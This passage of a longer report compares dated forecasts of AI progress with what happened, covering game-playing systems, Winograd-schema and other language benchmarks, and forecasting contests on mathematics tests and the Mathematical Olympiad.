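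In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind published the results the next month, and players disputed how fair the contest had been. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than a typical professional, but in some battles it made more than 1,000 a minute with a precision no person could match. It also received data about every visible unit on the map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera to see one area at a time. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera, and Komincz beat it in a live game in January 2019.

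A later version, with the camera and tighter limits on its speed, played anonymously on the game's public server. In October 2019 DeepMind reported that it ranked above 99.8% of players there. Ranking that high is not the same as beating the best players half the time, and the program still received a list of units rather than video. On a strict reading, therefore, the forecast was too fast, and Levermore scored it that way. If the forecast had been about beating professionals under any conditions, it would have been too slow by more than two years.

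The survey did not cover Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. The clearest dated statement about it was OpenAI's announcement in June 2018 that it aimed to beat a team of top professionals that August at The International, the game's world championship. OpenAI warned that it might not succeed, and its program, OpenAI Five, lost both matches there. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI's target, which was not quite a forecast, had been eight months too early.

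The match had restricted rules. Each player in Dota controls a "hero" with its own abilities, and the teams could choose from only 17 of more than 100. The number of possible hero combinations and the tactics a program has to learn grow very quickly as the pool gets larger. Under these rules, the program won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games when OpenAI let the public play against it for a few days.

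### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private before every turn, and their promises are not binding. A program must therefore persuade people as well as plan its moves. In November 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program that predicted what the other players would do. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

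Cicero did not play the world's best players, and the league limited each negotiation to a few minutes, which gave people little time to form elaborate plots. The result surprised many observers, but Diplomacy was not on the 2016 list, and there seems to be no well-known earlier prediction precise enough to score.

### Atari and Angry Birds

The 2016 panel made forecasts for two sets of simpler video games. One task was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. Before the survey, DeepMind's best-known Atari program had beaten the testers on 47% of the games in its test set. Respondents who gave dates saw a 10% chance of success within five years and a 50% chance within ten. The combined median was 8.8 years.

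In March 2020, less than four years after the survey, DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human standard on all 57 games in the usual benchmark. The typical respondent had given the task less than a 10% chance of being done by then. However, the task covered all Atari games, and the console has hundreds. Researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a list of suitable games, so a program that could learn those could probably learn most of the others. Levermore did not include the task among the ten he judged done by 2023, but counting Agent57 as a success would have brought his total to 11.

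The other task was to beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds, a game in which the player knocks down towers with a catapult. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported a combined median of three years for this task, the shortest of all 32, but AI had not done it by February 2023. The organisers of an annual Angry Birds competition for AI programs cited the survey's forecast on their website as pressure to do better.

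Angry Birds is surely not harder than Go, but the companies with the most money worked on more famous games. The survey asked only what was feasible, so the panel was right if DeepMind could have beaten the best Angry Birds players in 2019 but didn't try.

The panel was also too optimistic about how soon programs would learn from as little practice as people need. It expected that by 2021, or early 2023 on the combined figure, a program would beat human novices on half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play. The nearest result by the deadline was EfficientZero's in 2021, when it matched human testers on the median game in a smaller set after two hours of play. The panel was more cautious about Go. Its combined median was 17.6 years, or early 2034, for a program to beat the best players after playing only as many games as they had. AI Impacts told respondents that AlphaGo had probably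 played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life.

### The forecasts side by side

Where the table gives two years for a survey forecast, they come from the people who gave dates and from the combined figure.

| Forecast | Predicted date | Actual date | Caveat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go: win without a handicap (Coulom, 2014) | 2024 | October 2015 | Offhand remark in an interview |
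| Go: beat the world champion (Bostrom, 2014) | About 2024 | March 2016 | Depended on how he compared ranks |
| Go: world-champion strength (Hsu, 2007) | By 2017 | March 2016 | Right date, wrong method |
| Poker: good enough to win the World Series | 2019 or 2020 | July 2019 | Six players at a table, not a tournament |
| StarCraft 2: match the best players from video | 2021 or 2022 | Not done by February 2023 | Professionals lost in 2018 to a program with a fuller view |
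| Dota 2: beat top professionals (OpenAI, 2018) | August 2018 | April 2019 | A developer's target, and only 17 heroes |
| Diplomacy | No forecast found | November 2022 | Strong league play, not a champion's defeat |
| Atari: beat testers on all games | 2025 or 2026 | March 2020 | 57 games out of hundreds |
| Atari: beat novices on half the games after 20 minutes | 2021 or 2023 | Not done by February 2023 | Nearest result needed two hours of play |
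| Angry Birds: beat the best players | 2019 or 2020 | Not done by February 2023 | Large laboratories showed little interest |

Of the nine scorable forecasts, three were too slow, two were about right and four were too fast. Nine forecasts are too few to show that forecasters usually underestimate AI at games, and the three about Go are not independent because they concern the same breakthrough. The balance also depends on how one interprets the forecasts' wording. Accepting AlphaStar's 2018 victories as good enough, for example, would make four forecasts too slow and three too fast.

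The results also depended on which games the laboratories chose. DeepMind picked Go partly because it was a famous unsolved problem, and that fame had also led journalists to ask experts when it would be solved. Dota 2 and Diplomacy attracted large projects but hardly any outside forecasts, while Angry Birds had a confident forecast and no large project. To predict the date for Go correctly in 2014, Coulom would have had to foresee both how well neural networks would play and that a company as rich as Google would soon put a large team on the problem.

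## Language tests designed to need common sense

Coulom and the survey panel named years in their predictions, but hardly anyone did so for the language tests that other researchers were designing around the same time. These researchers thought a machine would need common sense to pass the tests. AI reached human scores on most of them within a few years. This counts as experts underestimating AI only if they had predicted slower progress.

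### The trophy and the suitcase

The best known of these tests is the Winograd Schema Challenge. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed it in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Levesque thought that conversation let programs hide behind jokes and evasions. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, such as:

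- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The machine gets one of the two sentences and has to work out what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy if the word is "big" and the suitcase if the word is "small". People find this easy because they know large things don't fit into small containers. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will get one sentence right and the other wrong, so it will average 50%.

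Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), explained why they also expected word statistics to fail. A program that counts which words appear near each other could work out who is pregnant in a sentence about women and pills, so they excluded sentences like that. Such counts would not help with the trophy and the suitcase, because either can be big or small. The three called a good schema "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge collection of text would probably not help much, as long as nobody had posted the answers online. In their hardest example, which came from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared or advocated violence. The paper calls it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of "feared" and "advocated" could reveal who "they" were.

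They thought the most likely way to pass was to write down commonsense knowledge in a formal language and give the program rules for reasoning with it. But if statistical methods worked better, they wrote, "so be it".

### The scores from 2016 to 2020

The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place in New York in July 2016, with a $25,000 prize for any program that scored at least 90% in both rounds. The first round had 60 pronoun problems, taken mostly from books. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, reports that four teams entered six programs. The best score was 48%, or 58% after the organisers corrected a punctuation problem in the input files. No program reached the second round, which would have used real Winograd schemas.

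Charles Ortiz, one of the organisers, told IEEE Spectrum that random guessing would have scored 44%. A guesser would reach the winning score of 58% about one time in fifty, and the best of six guessers would reach it about one time in ten, so the score is only weak evidence that the program could do the task at all. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that 21 volunteers did much better on a larger set of candidate problems, with 91% of their answers matching the intended ones.

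*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) collects later results on a standard set of 273 sentences from Winograd schemas. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models from OpenAI, BERT is from Google and RoBERTa is from Facebook.

| Date | System | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Hand-written rules and web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Language models built for the task | 63.7% |
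| 2019 | GPT-2, no extra training | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, extra training on pronoun questions | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, extra training on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, no extra training | 88.3% |

People scored 86.5% in one study of these sentences and 92.1% in another, so RoBERTa and GPT-3 were about as good as people.

Most of these language models worked out what "it" referred to by comparing probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so one can replace "it" with "the trophy", then with "the suitcase", and see which sentence gets the higher probability. This method did not require anyone to write down facts about containers.

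The largest jump, from 72.5% to 90.1%, took six months. RoBERTa was a better model than BERT, and it was also trained on about 40,000 practice questions in the same style. GPT-3 did almost as well without such practice, although Elazar, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Back to Square One* (2021) that its training text included some of the test questions.

### WinoGrande

The practice questions came from *WinoGrande*, a project to build a harder test. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that language models were doing well on Winograd schemas by picking up accidental clues in the wording. They paid online workers to write 77,000 questions and kept the 53,000 that other workers judged sound. To filter out questions with hidden clues, they used a language model to turn each question into a list of numbers, then trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on a random part of the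 data, to predict the answers from those numbers alone. A question became a candidate for removal if more than three-quarters of the predictions for it were right. About 12,000 questions remained after filtering.

One of the removed questions was about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting. A program can solve it by matching the pleasant word "exciting" to the balls the monkey loved.

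People scored 94% on the filtered test and the best model scored 79.1%. The gap closed quickly. Kocijan and colleagues list model scores of 84.6% and 89.4% in 2020 and 91.3% in 2021. In 2022 a Google model called ST-MoE passed the human score with about 96%. All of these systems had trained on WinoGrande's practice questions. GPT-4, which saw only a few examples, scored 87.5% in 2023.

The test also had flaws. More than half of the filtered questions had lost their twin sentence, the original safeguard against tricks. Some questions gave away the answer, such as one that mentions "square tablecloths" just before asking whether the tables or the tablecloths were square.

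### GLUE, SuperGLUE and HellaSwag

GLUE (2018) combined nine language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, into a single score. SuperGLUE, by much the same team, replaced most of them with harder tasks. Each HellaSwag question gives the start of an everyday scene and four possible continuations, only one of which is real. A language model generated the other three, which the designers selected because they fooled other models but not people.

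| Test | Launch | Best score at launch | Human baseline | AI reached human level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLUE | April 2018 | About 70 | 87.1 | June 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | January 2021 |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | 47.3% | 95.6% | About March 2023 (GPT-4, 95.3%) |

The human baselines for GLUE and SuperGLUE come mostly from online workers with brief training, so experts might do better.

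GLUE included a set of Winograd schemas, rewritten as true-or-false questions about whether one sentence follows from another. In 2018, systems based on BERT did no better on these than always giving the most common answer would have. By June 2019 the best score was 89%, against 96% for people. Much of the improvement came from a method by Vid Kocijan and others, which turned the questions back into a choice between two nouns. The low early scores were therefore partly due to the format of the questions rather than the difficulty of working out what the pronouns referred to.

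### Clues in the wording

Even the original schemas, which experts wrote by hand, contain clues to the answer. In one schema, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired in one version and removed in the other. People often repair roofs but seldom trees, so word association is enough to work out what "it" means. Other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved this way.

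Elazar and colleagues looked for clues that people might miss. They cut each sentence down to the part with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large", which should make the question unanswerable. After training on WinoGrande, RoBERTa still scored 65% on these fragments, when guessing would give 50%. It scored only 53% on fragments of WinoGrande's own questions, which suggests that the filter had worked.

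These clues can't explain most of the success. If the fragments revealed about 30% of the answers and the model guessed the rest, it would be expected to score about 65%. To reach its full score of 89.7%, it would still have to answer about 85% of the other questions correctly. Leaving out the 37 sentences with obvious associations lowered its score by only a quarter of a percentage point.

Elazar and colleagues also gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right, which lowered RoBERTa's score from 89.7% to 79.4%. The drop is not strong evidence against the model, because errors scattered at random would have lowered the score almost as much (0.897 × 0.897 is about 80%).

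Their strongest evidence is that models without any training on Winograd-style questions did no better than chance when only complete pairs were counted. They concluded that the models had learned most of the necessary skill from that training. This may be true of BERT and RoBERTa, but it doesn't explain GPT-3's results, because GPT-3 had no such training. Kocijan and colleagues concede that the analysis doesn't cover systems like GPT-3.

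### Rewritten tests and newer models

If a model understands a sentence, it should also understand a paraphrase. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded WinoGrande questions so that the missing noun came at the end. All ten models in their main comparison did worse, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Meta's Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%.

Memorised answers are an unlikely cause of the drop. Gevers and colleagues searched the training text of two older model families for the 1,267 WinoGrande questions and found 22 in one collection and none in the other, yet both families showed a similar drop. The scoring may be partly responsible, because the researchers compared the probabilities of the words after the missing noun in the original version, but of the nouns themselves in the reworded version. Memorisation probably matters more for the original Winograd sentences, 58%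 of which appear in one widely used training collection. On a sample of 100 Winograd sentences, rewording lowered Llama 2 70B's score from 88% to 66%.

*Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2024) changed the schemas so that word associations pointed to the wrong answer. In one original schema, a man can't lift his son because he is so weak. In the changed version, a bodybuilder can't lift a frail senior because he is so weak. The logic is the same, but "weak" now suggests the senior. GPT-4 Turbo scored 86% on the original schemas and 54% on the hand-written reversed ones, which is good evidence that word associations influenced its answers.

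The prompt also made a large difference. The models could often do the reasoning but did not do so by default. With a single worked example, GPT-4 Turbo scored 76% on the reversed questions. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 31% to 65% with an example, and to 78% when Han and colleagues told it to replace the characters with neutral labels such as "PersonX" before answering.

The leading models of 2025 and 2026 seem to have no published scores on these rewritten sets. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 models on WinoWhat and three other reworked tests, but all were openly available and from 2024 or earlier. The newest models would probably do much better than GPT-4 Turbo, given how much a single example helped it, but this is a guess.

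Their study does give some reason not to dismiss the original tests. If scores on the originals came mostly from shortcuts, the cleaned-up versions should better predict how models do on related tasks, but in general they didn't. On one such task, which asks what a person with a mistaken belief will do, the ranking of models had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking on WinoGrande (1 would be a perfect match), but only 0.35 with their ranking on WinoWhat.

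### Which expectations were wrong

Ortiz seems to be the only person who made a dated forecast about Winograd schemas. In 2016 he told IEEE Spectrum that he didn't think anybody would pass by February 2018, when the organisers planned to hold a second contest. The contest never took place, but he was right, since the best score listed for 2018 is 64%.

HellaSwag came closest to a numerical forecast. It extrapolated a line fitted to the scores of existing models and estimated that, without better algorithms or hardware, reaching human level would take about a billion hours of training on one graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years. Algorithms and hardware both improved, so this doesn't count as an error. The estimate was also less discouraging than it sounds, because 25,000 such processors would finish the work in under five years. Dated forecasts of scores on language tests became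 more common only in 2021, when forecasting contests began to cover tests such as MMLU (exam questions) and later QuALITY (questions about long passages).

Designers also described their tests as hard or built to last. Levesque and colleagues called their challenge "far beyond the current state of the art" in 2012, which was still true four years later. The SuperGLUE paper's title calls the test "stickier" than GLUE, and it lasted 20 months, compared with 14 for GLUE. These statements include no dates, so one can't score them as too slow, but they may still reflect private expectations of slow progress. Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, who helped design the Winograd challenge, admit that the success of language models went against their "expectations and predictions".

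The test's designers were most clearly wrong about method. In 2012 Levesque and colleagues wrote that a large collection of text would probably not help much, and that doing better than guessing required working out what was going on in the sentence. GPT-3 learned from text alone and scored 88%. Either it picked up some common sense from text, or the test doesn't require common sense, as Kocijan and colleagues now believe, and the designers were wrong about what it measured. In both cases they underestimated how well a system trained on text would score, but nobody can convert that error into a number of years.

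Some critics had expected AI systems to pass the test. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in an email that engineers would find clever brute-force techniques that solved the challenge without any understanding. Two months later Eduard Hovy, a language researcher, said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably crack it. Kocijan was a graduate student when he and his colleagues reached 72.5%. Kocijan and colleagues picked out these warnings in hindsight, so the warnings don't show what most researchers expected. Hofstadter was only partly right, because he had imagined tricks designed for this narrow problem, and GPT-3 was a general-purpose system.

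## Forecasting contests on mathematics and reasoning tests, 2021 to 2025

Starting in 2021, researchers and funders paid forecasters to predict how AI systems would score on specific tests by set dates. Three contests covered many of the same topics. In two of them, forecasters' largest errors were on mathematics. In the third, they underestimated some kinds of progress and overestimated others.

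### The Hypermind contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest from Hypermind, a company whose forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. They predicted the best score that any AI system would have achieved on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025:

- MATH, a set of problems from contests for strong American high-school students, with no answers to choose from
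- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, from high-school to professional level
- Something Something v2, which tests whether a program can recognise what is happening in a short video
- adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a program can still identify small pictures after someone has altered them slightly to fool it

MATH looked especially hard. The best system scored 6.9% when the contest began, while the computer science students who tried the problems scored between 40% and 90%. According to Planned Obsolescence, the test's designers had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and thought substantial progress would require better algorithms. On MMLU, GPT-3 had scored 44%, compared with 25% for guessing and about 90% for an expert in each subject.

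The first forecasts came due in June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters were 90% sure would contain them. A calibrated group would miss two or more of four independent results only about one time in twenty, but these results were not independent, because large language models set both of the surprising scores. The forecasters overestimated only one result, for resistance to altered pictures. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI's capabilities were advancing quickly while its safety was not.

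Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, set the MATH record. It wrote out its working step by step, and Google took the most common answer from many attempts. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the date the forecasts were for. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if Google had published a day later.

Even with a delay, the forecast for the following year would have been too low. The forecasters had predicted 21% for June 2023, and the record by then was 69.6%. Their prediction for June 2025 was 52%, a score Minerva nearly reached three years early. In 2025 the best models scored above 97% on a 500-question sample of the test.

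The forecasters may not have been trying hard, because each benchmark had a prize pool of only $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per question for each of the 60 to 70 participants. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range they could enter, so some may have looked more confident than they were.

Two other forecasts suggest that neither problem explains the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good general record, published his own predictions and later said that even without the limit, he would very probably have given a MATH result that high less than a 5% chance. He thought the limit might explain his miss on MMLU. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, for a forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. Its members could enter any range, and they gave only about a one in four chance of a score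 above 50% by then.

Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. He himself had found the forecast of 52% by 2025 surprisingly high, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. But these were impressions and casual remarks, and almost no researchers had recorded numerical forecasts in advance.

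### Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023

On 17 July 2022, just over two weeks after Minerva, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, which he later assessed in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile, which means he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result, 86.4% by OpenAI's GPT-4, fell at his 66th percentile. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. Both results were near the middle of his predicted range, which is a good sign, but two results are very little evidence of how well he forecasts.

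Steinhardt's reasoning also held up fairly well. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and thought it easy to imagine that they would add 14 points to Minerva's score. The actual gain was about 19. He guessed afterwards that eight points came from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, five from a bigger model, four from a better balance between the model's size and the amount of training text, and two from training on more data, which he had forgotten to consider. He had also forgotten that a new model might have less specialised training in mathematics than Minerva.

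The score also depended on which methods the rules allowed. The paper that set the MATH record described another method that scored about ten points higher but didn't count because it was trained on forbidden data. If it had counted, Steinhardt's slight overestimate would probably have become an underestimate. A few weeks after the deadline, other researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% when it could run computer code. One of the test's designers objected that contestants cannot use calculators, and that many of the problems become much easier if a short program can try a thousand possible answers.

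The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters did worse, although they had an extra month and could read his predictions. In July 2022 their median for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt said at the time that this seemed too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. GPT-4's score was again far outside the forecasters' range. They did better on MATH, where their range contained the result and was narrower than Steinhardt's.

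These results changed his view of experts. In 2022 he had thought that researchers underestimated progress even more than professional forecasters did. A year later he thought experts could forecast quite well if they gave formal probabilities and had some reason to be accurate, whereas the poor forecasts he remembered had mostly been remarks in hallways.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

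A larger comparison of experts and professional forecasters began in June 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in one of these subjects or in catastrophic risk generally. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these numbers are probably swapped, since it also reports that 88 superforecasters answered a question about AI risk.

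The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds. Participants worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and explaining them in writing. They could win prizes for accuracy and for good arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to narrow the disagreement between the two sides about the threats themselves. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

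By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four concerned AI's performance on tests. They covered MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (questions about long passages) and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

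| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a test score, the probability in these averages is presumably the chance the group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. Even a calibrated group would average only 50% on that measure, because results would fall evenly across its forecast percentiles. On this reading, the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY scores fell at about the experts' 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles. The experts' forecasts were too low each time, but none of the results should have greatly surprised them. The superforecasters did worse, with results at about their 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles, though none was above their 95th.

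If the three scores were independent, a calibrated group would see all of them in the top fifth of its range less than once in a hundred times:

0.201 × 0.201 × 0.201 ≈ 0.008

The equivalent figure for the experts is about 8%. But the same language models were improving on all three tests. If the scores moved together perfectly, the superforecasters' result would have a probability of about 7%, the smallest of their three figures, and the experts' result would have a probability of about 21%. There is therefore moderately strong evidence that the superforecasters were too pessimistic, but the experts' errors on the three scores could easily be bad luck.

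The superforecasters were much further off in the opening stage, when their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were submitting those forecasts, so they had left almost no room for two more years of progress. Steinhardt thought some of them might have run out of time and that the experts may have heard about Minerva sooner. The superforecasters raised their predictions substantially by October.

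Both groups also misjudged how much companies would spend. They expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between about $100 million and $180 million. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that their forecast for 2024 was already wrong by July 2023. It must have been too low, since a forecast of the most expensive run by a future date can't be proved too high before that date. The experts had started with much higher figures but lowered them after talking to the superforecasters, which made them less accurate on this question.

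The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so a general reluctance to expect technical progress doesn't explain why they underestimated AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

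Experts in AI and climate technology expected faster progress in their fields than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups did about equally well. The experts' better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a habit of expecting rapid change in their own field, in a period when AI did change rapidly. The number of AI specialists may also have been small, since only nine gave a date for a form of advanced AI in the same tournament.

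The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat simple rules such as assuming a trend would continue. Accuracy on these questions was not associated with any particular view of long-run risk.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The lowest probabilities in the tournament's table were for the Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. Contestants write full proofs for six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points. Five correct solutions are usually enough for a gold medal, and in some years four are.

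Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024, so gold was no longer a remote prospect by the summer of 2025. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that no AI system had yet matched a gold medallist, but that "the baseline is high". On 19 July OpenAI announced a gold-level score by an experimental language model. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), said the model had worked under the students' time limits, without tools or internet access, and had written its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind then announced an official gold-level result for a version of its Gemini model, which had solved five of the six problems.

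The superforecasters had given gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The result is evidence in favour of the experts, whose probability was about 3.7 times as high, but both groups thought it very unlikely. Both forecasts came after Minerva had shown how quickly language models could improve at mathematics.

Two well-known writers on AI risk had given odds on the same event before Minerva. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had long disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance. In November 2021 they looked for a prediction they disagreed on that could be checked fairly soon, and settled on whether an AI would be able to win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025.

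Christiano first put the chance below 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking at past problems and the scores needed for a medal. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, worked out in advance what the result would say about their judgement. He measured this in bits, where one bit of evidence doubles the weight that one person's views deserve relative to the other's:

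If an AI wins gold: log₂(16/8) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

If no AI wins gold: log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano

Yudkowsky therefore gained only one bit in July 2025. He too had thought gold unlikely, and Christiano called the question mostly a test of his own intuition about a field he had never worked in. But Christiano also wrote that if an AI won gold, his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%.

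Yudkowsky and Christiano had to clear up differences in their wording. The public challenge they were discussing required the program to be open-source before the contest, which Yudkowsky rejected as an irrelevant obstacle. He had also spoken of the technical ability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano meant an AI built before the contest. On the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the play-money website Manifold, Christiano proposed settling the question by his own definition. The market later resolved to yes, and he agreed.

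Christiano was right to doubt a harder event, giving a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally the sixth, at one of these Olympiads. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the models that won gold in 2025 all failed on problem six. Several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 Olympiad, solving the hardest problem one year after the deadline for his forecast.

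Some people had expected gold sooner than any of these forecasters did. One reader of Christiano's post put the chance at 30%. Soon after the Manifold market opened in early 2022, another reader sold shares in it until its probability of gold fell from 58% to 40%, and thought even that was too high. The market was new, used play money and had few traders, so it is weak evidence of informed opinion, but its probabilities were much closer to the outcome than the tournament's.

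Metaculus forecasters revised their estimates gradually. Their forecast for Olympiad gold moved from about ten years away to about seven after Minerva. In a version of Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) from before the 2025 result, the median date was April 2026, with a one in four chance of gold before February 2025. Because they could keep revising their answers, these forecasters ended up close to the actual date, while those in the tournament had to stop in October 2022.

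### The AI progress tournament on Metaculus

MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad measure what AI can do. A Metaculus tournament also covered the AI industry and AI research. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned the forecasts in 2019, on questions about events six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed the crowd's forecasts as they stood when each question closed.

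The analysis looked at where each result fell in the crowd's forecast range. If the forecasts had no bias, results should be spread evenly from the bottom of the range to the top, and over all the questions together they were. Splitting the questions into four groups gave a different picture:

| Subject | Example | Crowd's error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks | Best score on a test of text or images | Underestimated progress |
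| Computing power | Total power of the 500 fastest supercomputers | Overestimated progress |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Overestimated progress |
| Economic indicators | Stock-market value of certain technology companies | Slightly overestimated, but possibly by chance |

The gap between benchmarks and the other subjects was too large to be explained by chance, though this is less certain for the economic indicators. Open Philanthropy suggested that AI may have improved surprisingly fast on tests while attention, investment and practical effects grew more slowly than people expected, but it also gave reasons to doubt this. Most of the 500 fastest supercomputers run scientific simulations rather than AI, and some of the leading ones have no graphics processors. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend mostly on conference deadlines.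 Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The overestimates of computing power and publications are therefore weak evidence of whether people overestimate what AI can do. They do show that the forecasters weren't cautious about every number connected with AI. They also make the overall finding of no bias hard to interpret, because that finding depends on how many questions of each kind the organisers happened to write. With more benchmark questions and fewer about publications, the same forecasters would have looked too pessimistic.

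The forecasts were not very accurate in either direction. Metaculus compares the probability a forecast placed near the true value with the probability an even spread over the allowed range would have placed there. The score is the logarithm of that ratio, so a forecast no better than the even spread scores zero. Forecasts in this tournament averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the website, and about 30% scored below zero. When the crowd expected too much, it was usually wrong by a wide margin, with the result falling below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th.

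Forecasts about two years ahead scored no worse than those less than a year ahead, and questions with about 100 forecasters scored no better than those with 25. The largest misses were spread across computing power, economic indicators and benchmarks for text and images. Open Philanthropy found no common cause for these misses and no sign that a result published a day before the deadline had made an otherwise good forecast wrong.

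Earlier Metaculus forecasts don't show a tendency to underestimate AI. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred. Forecasts on 34 questions from a smaller series in 2019 and 2020 showed no bias in either direction. That series included AI safety experts and some of the website's best forecasters.

### A few models behind many misses

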